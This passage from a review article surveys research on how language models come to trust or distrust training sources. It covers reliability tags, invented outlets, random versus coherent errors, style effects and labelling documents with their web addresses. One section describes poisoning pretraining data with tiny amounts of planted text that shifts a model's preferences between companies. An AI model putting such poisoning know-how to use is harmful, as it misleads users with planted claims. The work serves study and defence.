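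The last row fits the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A model that has learned to go from Cleopatra to xyz may not be able to go from xyz to Cleopatra, which is what the test requires. The exception was the order name, alias, tag, which did produce a difference between the tags on questions about the person's life. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect a different mechanism in that case, partly because accuracy for the unreliable tag was falling during the second stage.

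The weak result for a tag at the end has a simpler explanation, which is that the model has to predict the name before it sees the tag, so the tag cannot influence that prediction. A source label at the end of a document would probably have less effect than the same label at the top. The effect also appeared when the definition was an ordinary sentence instead of a bare string, with the tag placed before a sentence of the form "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra".

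The effect was stronger in larger models. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, since a model can only recognize a false definition if it has learned the relevant facts, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK. They also found the effect in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B. On a harder dataset about books, films and other creative works, the effect was smaller, and only the largest GPT-Neo model in that family showed it.

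The paper also counts its results on T5-3B, which has a different architecture, as a replication, but those results are mixed. When T5 trained on all the data at once, its accuracy fell as training went on, and the researchers write that it is unclear what was happening. In the two-stage version on creative works, T5 showed no difference between the tags in the first stage and no implicit meta-learning.

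The effect does not depend on pretraining on ordinary language. The researchers trained a tiny model from scratch on a task in which each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and the questions asked whether that number appeared in a list of eight. The effect was weak but statistically very clear over 50 runs. When they gave the model more training questions per alias, its accuracy rose to about 99% and the definitions stopped making any difference, because the model could work out each number from the questions alone. If the same holds for real text, a source's reliability should matter most for facts that appear in few documents, since a model can learn a common fact from many places.

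The effect also appears without language. In an image version of the experiment, an alias was a grid of handwritten digits, a definition gave a label for every digit in the grid, and a question asked for the label of one highlighted digit. A strip of black and white squares along the top served as the tag. An image classifier with 28.6 million parameters learned more from new definitions whose strip had previously marked reliable ones, but only when the training data contained at least 50 pairs of grids and labels. The effect grew with the number of pairs.

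When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the two stages together, the effect was as strong as before, so evidence about a source does not have to come before the statements it applies to. But the model went through the mixed data 20 times, so from the second pass on it had already seen all the evidence. In pretraining, a model sees most documents once or a few times, and late evidence may come after most of the statements it applies to. The mixed experiment cannot show whether order matters in pretraining.

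The second check put each definition in the same document as its question, as in a prompt. The model learned to rely on the good tag's definitions and ignore the bad tag's, and it did the same for new aliases that appeared only in the test. This shows that a model can learn to use source tags in a prompt if it was trained on documents where using them helps answer the question. Whether trust learned from separate documents carries over to a prompt remains untested here, because the definition came before the question in both training and test.

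### Gradient alignment

Training on the second-stage definitions gives the model no reward for answering questions about bgn, so the improvement needs an explanation. The first one that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose concerns gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error on a piece of text rises fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. In plain gradient descent with step size η, a step on a definition D changes the error on a question Q by approximately

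change in error on Q ≈ −η (∇D · ∇Q)

Here ∇D and ∇Q are the two gradients. When they point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also reduces the error on the question. If they are at right angles, the model can learn to predict the definition perfectly without improving on the question.

The hypothesis is that the first stage moves the model to a point where definitions with the reliable tag have gradients that line up with those of their questions, and definitions with the unreliable tag line up less well. A later step on "bgn is Darwin" then happens to improve the answers about bgn. To test this, the researchers computed the average alignment

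E[ρ] = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇Defᵢ, ∇QAᵢⱼ)

where n is the number of aliases, k is the number of questions about each, and ρ measures how similar two gradients are. Their main choice for ρ was cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. They took the measurements on the second-stage aliases while the model was still training on first-stage data. It had therefore never trained on the definition of bgn or on any question about it.

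Alignment was higher for the reliable tag by both cosine similarity and dot product. The squared distance between the two gradients showed either no difference or the opposite pattern. The researchers attributed this to the reliable tag's gradients being larger overall, which increases the distance between them even if they point in similar directions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because, by the first formula, a larger dot product between a definition and its questions means almost the same thing as the definition helping with those questions, at least for the first small step. The measurement confirms that the first stage had prepared the model to learn differently from the two tags, but it does not explain how ordinary training did this.

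Krasheninnikov and colleagues draw on earlier theory about training with small batches for this. A batch is the set of documents that the model processes before each adjustment. In this theory, small batches push a model towards points where the gradients of different batches agree, and the effect weakens in proportion as batches grow. Implicit meta-learning should then fade with larger batches, and it did, almost disappearing when one batch held nearly the whole dataset. But large batches also made the model worse at everything else, so it may have learned too little for any difference to show. In a smaller Pythia model, the trend may have begun to reverse at the smallest batch size.

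The meta-learning algorithm MAML is designed to search for parameters from which a few more training steps will generalise well, and other researchers have attributed its success largely to gradient alignment. In the tag experiment, ordinary training reached such parameters without being designed to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they do not yet fully understand which properties of the data make this happen.

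### Selective retrieval

The second explanation is that the difference arises when the model answers questions. On this account, the model stores definitions from the two tags in slightly different places in its weights. In the first stage, it learns to use only the reliable tag's definitions when it answers questions. New definitions go into the same two places, so the model later uses the Darwin definition but not the Curie one, although it has stored both.

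If the model retrieves the tag to determine whether to use a definition, its activations should reveal the tag while it processes a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, to identify the tag that had defined the alias in the question. The probe did no better than the 50% expected by chance when definitions had the standard order of tag, alias and name. It also could not detect whether the alias had a definition. The probe succeeded when the alias came first and the tag second.

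Since implicit meta-learning occurs with both orders, it probably does not depend on looking up the tag. A July 2024 summary by Krasheninnikov and colleagues calls the hypothesis wrong or incomplete as stated. A modified version remains possible, in which the model searches only the place where reliable definitions are stored and retrieves noise for every other alias. But a probe should then be able to distinguish noise from a real definition, and it could not.

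The probing evidence also has gaps. A simple probe can miss information that the model encodes in a more complicated way. The researchers ran the probe on aliases from the first stage, before the second stage began, so they never tested aliases like bgn and qwe. The two explanations could both be right, since one concerns why training favours the effect and the other where the model stores the result.

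Krasheninnikov and colleagues find it helpful to think of the model as having learned what the tags mean, with one standing for "is" and the other for "is not". They don't consider this an explanation, because knowing what a tag means does not by itself change how a model updates its weights. They also ran a version with no first stage, in which the words "is" and "is not" replaced the random tags. The model learned names better from the "is" statements when asked for them directly, but did no better on questions about the people's countries and other attributes. The random tags, after the first stage, had affected answers to both kinds of question. A track record in the data may therefore affect learning in a way that a word's ordinary meaning does not, which is a reason for caution about plain warnings on false documents.

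*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a more general version of the same idea. Abduction is reasoning from observations to the hypothesis that would best explain them. Here, the training data contains each source's statements and other documents that support some of them, and the hypothesis that one source is reliable would explain which statements are supported. This describes the inference well but does not identify which part of the training process carries it out.

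### Two invented news outlets

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question in *Taken out of context*, using sources that look more like real ones. They mainly studied whether a model can use facts from its training data that the prompt does not mention. In their second experiment, they invented 60 chatbots and had two fictional news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, give conflicting accounts of what each chatbot does.

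For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no outlet attached. The paper calls these "demonstrations", although they are only further statements, and each agrees with one of the two outlets. The reliability of TechNews was the share of these descriptions that agreed with it, and BusinessNews had the rest. The other 20 chatbots had no such descriptions. After fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, the researchers tested which outlet's account it gave for those 20:

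| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.98 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 |

The bottom row is the control, where neither outlet is better, so there is no basis for preferring TechNews. Its score of 0.60 is 12 chatbots out of 20, which could easily happen by chance. In the other rows, the model nearly always followed the better outlet on chatbots for which it had no independent evidence.

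The scores show which outlet the model preferred but not how strongly. A model that always gives its most probable answer would score close to 1 even if it assigned only slightly more probability to TechNews's account. So the score of 0.92 at 75% reliability does not mean that the model trusted TechNews too much. If it has to choose one account for every chatbot, it will be right most often by always choosing the more reliable outlet's.

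This experiment also supports a narrower conclusion than the one with tags. The model trained on both outlets' accounts of all 60 chatbots in a single stage, so it may have learned both accounts equally well and then drawn on one of them when it answered. It would then have learned which source to use in its answers, without any change in how much it learned from each. Even more simply, if the test questions resembled the descriptions with no outlet attached, the model could have succeeded by learning a formatting pattern, namely that unattributed text repeats TechNews.

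The test also required the model only to state what a chatbot does. In their other experiments, Berglund and colleagues gave the model the much harder task of acting on a description, for instance by answering in German after training on the statement that a chatbot called Pangolin does so. After training on repeated copies of one description per chatbot, GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% without this training. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it reached 17%. Berglund and colleagues tried combining this kind of test with sources of different reliability, but the early results were inconclusive.

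Repeated training on one statement can still teach a newer model to recite a fact without teaching it to use the fact flexibly, as *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) shows for Qwen3-4B. Extending the training from 24 to 192 steps did not improve the model's accuracy on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others. Training on 24 different ways of recalling and restating the fact helped much more. A test that only requires the model to repeat a source's claim can therefore overestimate how far the model has internalised it. The biographical questions about bgn are a better test because the model has to connect the alias to Darwin and then use what it already knows about him.

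A third experiment from 2023 bears on whether a model connects a source's name with truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on arithmetic written by invented agents, some more often right than others. When the data included a group of agents who shared truthful habits, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability for more truthful agents. Without such a group, the results varied widely. The model had learned how often to expect mistakes from each agent, which is different from learning less from what careless agents write.

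### From tags to natural text

All of these experiments on source reliability used artificial data, and their language models date from 2023 or earlier. The tag experiments also make learning much easier than real text would. Each tag is a single string in a fixed position and appears with 1,000 definitions, each with five relevant answers, and the model trains on this first-stage evidence 20 times. By contrast, the articles on a local newspaper's website cover matters that few other documents mention, and their style and reliability vary from page to page.

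The effect grew with model size in the Pythia family, which gives some reason to expect a stronger effect in current models. But it disappeared in experiments with large batches, and developers pretrain large models with very large batches, so it may instead be weaker. A pretraining batch is a tiny fraction of the dataset, however, unlike the batches in those experiments, and they do not show whether the absolute size or the fraction matters. Experiments that put domain names on useful documents are closer to pretraining, but in them a document's usefulness depends on how often its subject appears, not on whether its source is right.

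In Krasheninnikov's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), the evidence for the finding still comes from fine-tuning with aliases and invented tags. The thesis also reports that models retain traces of the order in which they learned facts.

Large models seem to learn something like a reliability tag for real outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on news items that paired different outlets with stronger or weaker content. The outlet's brand had 1.79 times as much weight as the content in the models' judgements of credibility. The researchers found a direction in one model's internal activations that corresponded to credibility, and shifting the activations along it reduced the brand's dominance over conflicting content by 41%. The same direction also affected the model's judgements of NPR, Al Jazeera and InfoWars,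 at 61% of the strength measured on the original outlets. If a model has placed real outlets on one general scale of credibility, it has learned which source labels go with reliable text. The study did not test whether such a model also learns less from new articles by the outlets at the bottom of the scale.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) comes closer to testing that. It studies synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents, all written as if a chosen claim were true. Citing the work on implicit meta-learning, the researchers varied how credible the documents looked, for instance by changing names or replacing technical language with everyday wording. Apparent credibility had no strong effect on how well the model learned the claim, although plain wording lowered belief on some tests, especially one that confronted the model with highly technical text.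 Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with the rest of the invented story mattered much more.

This is evidence against a large effect of source marks in natural-looking text, but it is not a close replication. The documents all supported the same claim, so a model had little reason to favour some over others, and that much repetition could hide an effect that was small even with perfectly informative tags. Also, a technical style or an impressive name is only a rough guide to reliability, and the model had to have learned its value during pretraining, whereas the training data had just shown how reliable each random tag was on 1,000 aliases. A small effect could therefore exist in both settings and still be too weak, without clear labels, to stop a model from learning an often-repeated falsehood.

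## Which falsehoods training filters out without source labels

Labels on training documents are worth adding only if they improve on what training does without them. Measuring that baseline requires training a model on documents that contradict each other, with no tag or difference in style to distinguish the true ones from the false ones. These experiments test what a model learns to trust during training rather than how it treats sources in its prompt.

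### Random errors and coherent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In one version of the data, the wrong solution contains a random slip and might end in 2x + 11. In the other, the errors are coherent, meaning that every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the bracket, which gives 2x + 5.

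The main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-generating program could have written, an average of 12 per problem for random errors and one for coherent errors. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

| Parameters | Random errors | Coherent errors | Coherent errors, solutions of equal length |
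|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The correct solution has a modest advantage over random errors at 86 million parameters, but no advantage over coherent errors at any model size. The figures for coherent errors fall slightly below 50% because the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get higher probability.

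Small models assign some probability to strings that never occur in their training data, so their low figures against random errors do not show a preference for falsehood. Even after training on related problems with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct solution a share of only 64.1%, while the largest gave it 99.7%. In a second dataset, where each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the advantage of correct solutions over random errors appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

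Training also failed to filter out coherent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and made consistent substitutions, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version of a new paragraph 46% to 49% of the time.

Consistency keeps many falsehoods from being filtered out, but not all of them. One consistent false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. The model favored the correct solution, whose share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

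### Why pairwise comparisons overstate the preference for truth

Researchers usually test whether a model prefers the right answer by comparing its probability with that of one wrong answer. Suppose half the training documents on a question give the right answer, and the other half are divided equally among ten wrong ones. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. It gets a perfect score on pairwise tests because the right answer is ten times as likely as any single wrong one. Adding up the wrong answers gives 50%, the same share as in the data, which correctly indicates that the model has no preference for the right answer.

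The same thing happens when a model has learned which kinds of slip occur but not which one goes with which problem. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model, the right solution beat the wrong one from the training data in 87.4% of pairs, and its share against that wrong solution alone was 77.6%. These figures are 37 and 28 points above chance, compared with 9 points when all possible wrong solutions count.

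This problem invalidated the central argument in the first version of Krestnikov's paper. When the wrong solutions followed one of two false rules, chosen at random, instead of a single rule, pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79%. Krestnikov took this as evidence that training filters out falsehoods that are harder to compress. But the summed share was 48% in both cases, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim in the revised paper. Another test varied the number of stored constants the false rule needed from 1 to 64, and the correct solution's share at 86 million parameters did not rise with that number. The idea in the paper's title, that training favors truth because it compresses better, remains an interpretation.

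Whether errors are scattered or coherent still affects what a model writes. If several wrong answers share half the probability, the right answer can easily be the most probable one, and a model that always writes its most probable answer will be right. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%.

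### Errors that follow a learnable pattern

Many unreliable sources fall somewhere between random slips and a single false rule. To study this middle ground, Krestnikov used wrong answers of the form

wrong answer = a · b + T[s]

where a · b is the true product, T is a fixed list of ten offsets, and s is a number from the problem that selects one of them. In the easiest version, s is the last digit of one number in the problem, so a model can learn which wrong answer to expect. Harder versions add up two or three last digits. In the random version, the program picks a wrong answer by chance. The score always counts the same set of about 17 possible wrong answers, so these versions differ only in how the training data chose among them. The results for new problems at 474 million parameters were:

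| What determines the wrong answer | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| A fixed formula too hard for the model to learn | 54.8% |
| The sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| The sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |

Making the error predictable moved the correct answer from about 5 points above 50% to about 7 points below. The gap was similar in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The second row shows that a pattern has this effect only if the model can learn it.

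A learnable pattern in the wrong answers removes the advantage of truth, but there is little evidence that it makes a model prefer the falsehood. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the digit selected, the correct one still had about 65% of the probability. Together, the figures imply that the correct answer had roughly 43%, the selected wrong answer a quarter and the remaining wrong answers a third. The model had learned the pattern only in part, and its low score may reflect uncertainty about the arithmetic. A single false rule is even easier to learn, and at this size the correct answer had 49.9% when compared with the one wrong answer that the rule produces.

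If this carries over to real text, a source that errs systematically is a bigger problem than a careless one with the same error rate. When a newspaper misprints figures in many different ways, the errors are scattered, and a model tends to learn the correct figures instead. When a lobby group understates every emissions figure by a third, the errors follow a rule, and a model that sees them without labels as often as the true figures may learn both, with no basis for favouring the true ones. Labels are most useful in this case, because the model could use them to predict when the understated figure will appear.

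### Frequency

One account of why truth sometimes wins is that a model favours whatever appears most often in its training data. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, compared the answers of GPT-J, the open 6-billion-parameter model, with the number of documents in its training data that mention the subject and each answer together. When asked who owns Bell Labs, the model preferred Google to the correct answer, Nokia. Google appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, and Nokia in 1,744. In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the answer it chose appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. When the candidates were limited to answers of the right type, picking the one that appeared with the subject most often was correct about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J was.

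For the rarest facts, the 38% rises to 95%, but much of that increase is expected, because when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, almost any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often. A more informative result is that, given the subject, GPT-J's choices for these rare facts had an average frequency of 0.26, against 0.01 for the right answers, so the model was choosing words that often accompany the subject. The counts include any document that mentions both words, whatever it says about them, so they measure association more than repeated claims.

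Krestnikov's data provide a direct test of how repeating a claim affects what models prefer. When a coherent error was as common as the truth, the smallest models preferred the false solution in 53% of pairs. This rose to 72% when 60% of the solutions were false, and to 90% when 80% were false. Each problem had only one possible false solution, so these results cannot be explained by probability being split among many errors.

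Random errors had less effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, compared with 20% for a model that reproduced the frequencies. The frequency account explains why the correct answer is often the most probable one in such data, since correct documents repeat one answer and incorrect ones disagree with each other, but it does not explain the extra 16 points or the 9-point advantage when correct and incorrect solutions are equally common.

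### Kinds of writers

Under Joshi and colleagues' persona account, a model that has learned to recognise truthful kinds of writers could give a true answer that is rare in its training data, if the question leads it to answer as those writers would.

To test this, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open chatbot model, on truthful answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The share of truthful answers to other questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary questions from two other datasets did not raise it. The training answers contained no facts that would help with the test questions, so they conclude that fine-tuning had switched the model from imitating one kind of writer to imitating another.

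The model may also have learned something simpler, such as answering "no" more often. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%, so the evidence that untruthfulness generalises is stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

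*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) also fits the persona account. It found that fine-tuning a model on harmless answers the model believed to be false made it more dishonest and overconfident in general.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, explain why predicting text might teach a model to track truthfulness. If false statements tend to appear together, then noticing one helps the model predict the next. They built artificial documents that each state two facts. In a fraction ρ of the documents both facts are right, and in the rest both are replaced at random. In the idealised case, knowing which kind of document it is reading saves the model this many bits when it predicts the second fact:

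saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit when half the documents are truthful, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. A model therefore gains less from learning to tell truthful from untruthful text when its data is cleaner, although small models still learned to do so when 99% of documents were truthful. They memorised the individual facts first and began to separate true from false statements much later in training.

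Evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of annotated news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this type record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that an attack did not take place would count as "false".

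The artificial documents also show how much the persona account depends on frequency. The "true" answer for each subject in these documents is just the most common one, so a falsehood that most writers repeated would count as true.

### An unreliable source that writes well

The two accounts make different predictions about a website that publishes false claims in polished prose. On the frequency account, the model adopts the site's claims only if they are more common in the data than the truth, however polished the prose. On the persona account, the outcome depends on how the model recognises truthful writers. If it goes by style, it trusts the site more because the prose resembles that of careful writers. If it goes by agreement with other documents, the polish doesn't help the site once enough documents contradict it.

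Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, ran an experiment that bears on this. They invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birthplaces and two employers. Five short biographies presented one set in one style, and five presented the other set in another. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on all of them, the researchers checked which version of each fact the model considered more probable:

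| Styles compared | Facts on which the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

Both versions were equally common in the fine-tuning data, so every row would be 50% if only that frequency mattered. Instead, the model favoured formal, well-spelled text. It preferred the newspaper version to the novel version even when the test sentences imitated a novel. Among the Pythia models, the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with size. Good writing therefore gives an unreliable source some advantage, though the score reflects only which version is more probable, not by how much.

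Agreement with other documents can cancel that advantage. Li and colleagues added neutrally written biographies that supported one version or the other for some of the people, then tested the model on the rest. When the newspaper and novel versions had equal support, the preference for newspaper style disappeared. When the novel versions had nine times as much support, the model favoured novels. This suggests that the model prefers formal text because such text agreed more often with other text in pretraining, which would combine the two accounts. The model would learn which styles tend to agree with the majority, then favour those styles on questions where there is no majority.

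A model would then be least likely to believe a polished but unreliable website on well-covered subjects and most likely to believe it on obscure ones. The website could also keep the advantage of its style for a long time, because one bad website among thousands of good ones would hardly change how much a model trusts formal prose. Li and colleagues did change how much a model trusted a whole style, but they used concentrated evidence in a small dataset. A model could learn to distrust the website in particular only through a narrower feature, such as its name. Style may also matter mainly when documents conflict, which would fit its weak effect in *Believe It or Not*.

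### Small amounts of planted text

A false claim can be very rare in the data as a whole and still be the most common claim on its subject. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of five sizes on web text containing tiny amounts of planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model preferred the favoured company in new comparisons. The table gives the change in percentage points from a model of the same size trained without planted text. The second figure in each cell is the change after supervised fine-tuning on data with no planted text.

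| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0, then +1.8 | +9.5, then +5.5 | +18.6, then +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5, then +4.2 | +15.1, then +2.9 | +19.6, then +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2, then +2.3 | +18.7, then +3.3 | +19.0, then +2.6 |

Planting one token in every 100,000 moved the largest model's preferences by 11 points, and planting 100 times as many less than doubled the shift. At the lowest rate, larger models shifted more, but they also trained on proportionally more text, so the largest saw 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest. The results therefore do not show that larger models are more easily influenced by planted text.

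Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. With 0.1% planted text, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. Part of the drop may be due to a change in the test format, which matched the planted text before fine-tuning and was a chat format afterwards.

These are preferences between companies, and many of the planted claims, such as that pilots prefer one manufacturer, are closer to opinion than to fact. Ordinary web text may also rarely compare the two companies on these points, leaving little for the planted text to contradict. It would contradict a planted claim about a well-documented fact far more often. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers consider where text came from when filtering it, which would catch some claims that can't be detected by repetition or style.

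## Labelling pretraining documents with their source

A developer can keep doubtful text and label it with its origin instead of filtering it out. Metadata conditioning is pretraining on documents preceded by information about them, such as their web address (URL), topic or quality score. Labels might help a model separate coherent errors from the truth, which training without labels fails to do. But most researchers have tried metadata conditioning as a way to train better models on less data, and none of the studies below measured credulity or source discernment. The studies mainly show whether a model learns what goes with each label, and a few results suggest that a label can also change how much the model learns.

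### How metadata conditioning works

The method goes back to CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues built in 2019. They put a "control code", such as the site a text came from, at the start of each training document. They could then steer the model's writing by starting a prompt with one of these codes.

In a current version, a developer might take a Wikipedia article and insert "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and a blank line above it. The model processes this label but does not have to predict it. For a label m and a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training minimises

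loss = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | m, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss sum covers only the document's tokens. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found in early trials that including the label's tokens slightly hurt the model's later performance. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 11 billion active parameters, trained with labels that give each document's content type, language, domain and source. Its developers counted the label tokens in the loss at first, then stopped, assuming the model had learned to use them.

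A label helps because a model without one has to guess the source from the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the prediction of an unlabelled model as

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, source) × P(source | text)

where the sum runs over the possible sources. Suppose a word has a 30% chance of coming next on Reddit and a 2% chance on Wikipedia, and the text so far fits both sites equally well. Without a label, the best prediction is 16%. With one, the model can predict 30% or 2%, whichever is right.

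The same formula suggests why training needs some documents without labels. A model that always has the label gets no practice at guessing the source, yet users seldom supply a label. Gao and colleagues compared four ways of training a model with 1.6 billion parameters:

| Training data | Average score on ten tests, without labels |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7 |
| Labels on every document | 50.3 |
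| Labels on 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Labels for the first 90% of training, none for the last 10% | 56.7 |

The last method is called MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"). The cooldown is the final phase of training, which uses no labels. Extending it to 20% of training made almost no difference, and 30% was slightly worse.

The last two rows also test data order, since both use the same proportion of labelled and unlabelled text. Saving the unlabelled text for the end gained only 0.3 points. Gao and colleagues estimate the noise in the average at 0.1, but the three runs they used shared the first 90% of their training, so the true noise is probably larger. Including some unlabelled text clearly matters, but the evidence that it has to come last is much weaker.

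### Repeated facts and junk

A label can also affect how many facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on short biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of information each model stored per parameter. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

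They then added junk to the training data. One token in eight came from "useful" biographies, whose facts recurred throughout training, and the other seven came from junk biographies of 100 million other people, so many that most never appeared and hardly any appeared twice. The table compares the capacity for useful facts with that of a model that saw each fact 100 times and was trained without junk.

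| Junk | Times the model saw each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely repeated | 100 | About 1/20 |
| Rarely repeated | 300 | About 1/3 |
| Rarely repeated | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| Rarely repeated, with a special token before useful text | 100 | About 1/2 |
| Rarely repeated, with a special token before useful text | 300 | About the same |
| Biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | About the same |

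Adding one token to the start of useful biographies therefore recovered most of a twentyfold loss. Without the token, the start of a biography doesn't show whether its facts will appear again, so the model may waste training on facts that never do. Constantly repeated junk does no harm, presumably because the model soon learns it and then changes little when it appears again.

The model could learn without being told that the token meant "useful", because the facts that followed the token kept recurring during training. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to the domain name "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. They argue that if every web page carried its domain name, a model would discover which domains were worth learning from without anyone having to list the good ones. Their experiment had only two kinds of text, though, and real websites do not fall neatly into two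 groups.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a label changes internalisation, since the model retained more from text with the token. But the useful text and the junk were both invented, and differed only in how often their facts recurred. In the experiments with random tags, by contrast, a tag's meaning depended on whether the statements it marked agreed with other text. An accurate local newspaper that reports each council vote once would count as junk by the standard of repetition, so domain names could make a model learn less from it than from a site that keeps repeating the same false claims.

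### Web addresses on real text

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on real web pages, labelling each with its domain. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, matched the average score of a model trained without labels on 240 billion, so it needed 33% fewer tokens. Labelling also raised the score at the other three sizes tested, by 0.2 points at 600 million parameters and 0.6 at both 3 and 8 billion. The labelled model was no better at predicting unlabelled text than the model trained without labels.

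Most of the one-point gain at 1.6 billion parameters comes from two of the ten tests. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and by 3.3 points on TruthfulQA, but fell on three other tests. The researchers trained each model only once, so the 33% figure is a rough estimate.

TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions, is the nearest thing in the study to a measure of credulity. Its results do not show that labels make a model less credulous:

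| Model and training text | TruthfulQA, no labels | TruthfulQA, MeCo |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |

DCLM, RefinedWeb and C4 are collections of web text. All three gains came from models of one size, and scores fell at the other three sizes. The 1.6-billion-parameter model with labels on every document scored even higher, at 41.0, despite having by far the worst average. TruthfulQA also does not vary who makes a claim.

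To find out what the model gains from a web address, Gao and colleagues replaced it with other labels:

| Label | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Ending only | org | 56.2 |
| Domain for the most common 0.2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | en.wikipedia.org | 56.4 |
| A random string for each site | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
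| A topic written by another model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

Random strings worked as well as real addresses, so the benefit does not depend on the words in the address. Documents from the same site still share a random string, so a model could in principle learn the site's reputation from their contents. But topic labels worked about as well, even though they group documents by subject and can give reliable and unreliable sources the same label. This suggests that the data saving comes from grouping documents in some way, whether or not the groups differ in reliability.

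Gao and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The model may learn to prioritise useful groups, as Allen-Zhu and Li propose, or it may only better organise what it learns, without distinguishing good groups from bad ones. Only the first would resemble trust, and their experiments do not show which is correct.

### Choosing an address for the prompt

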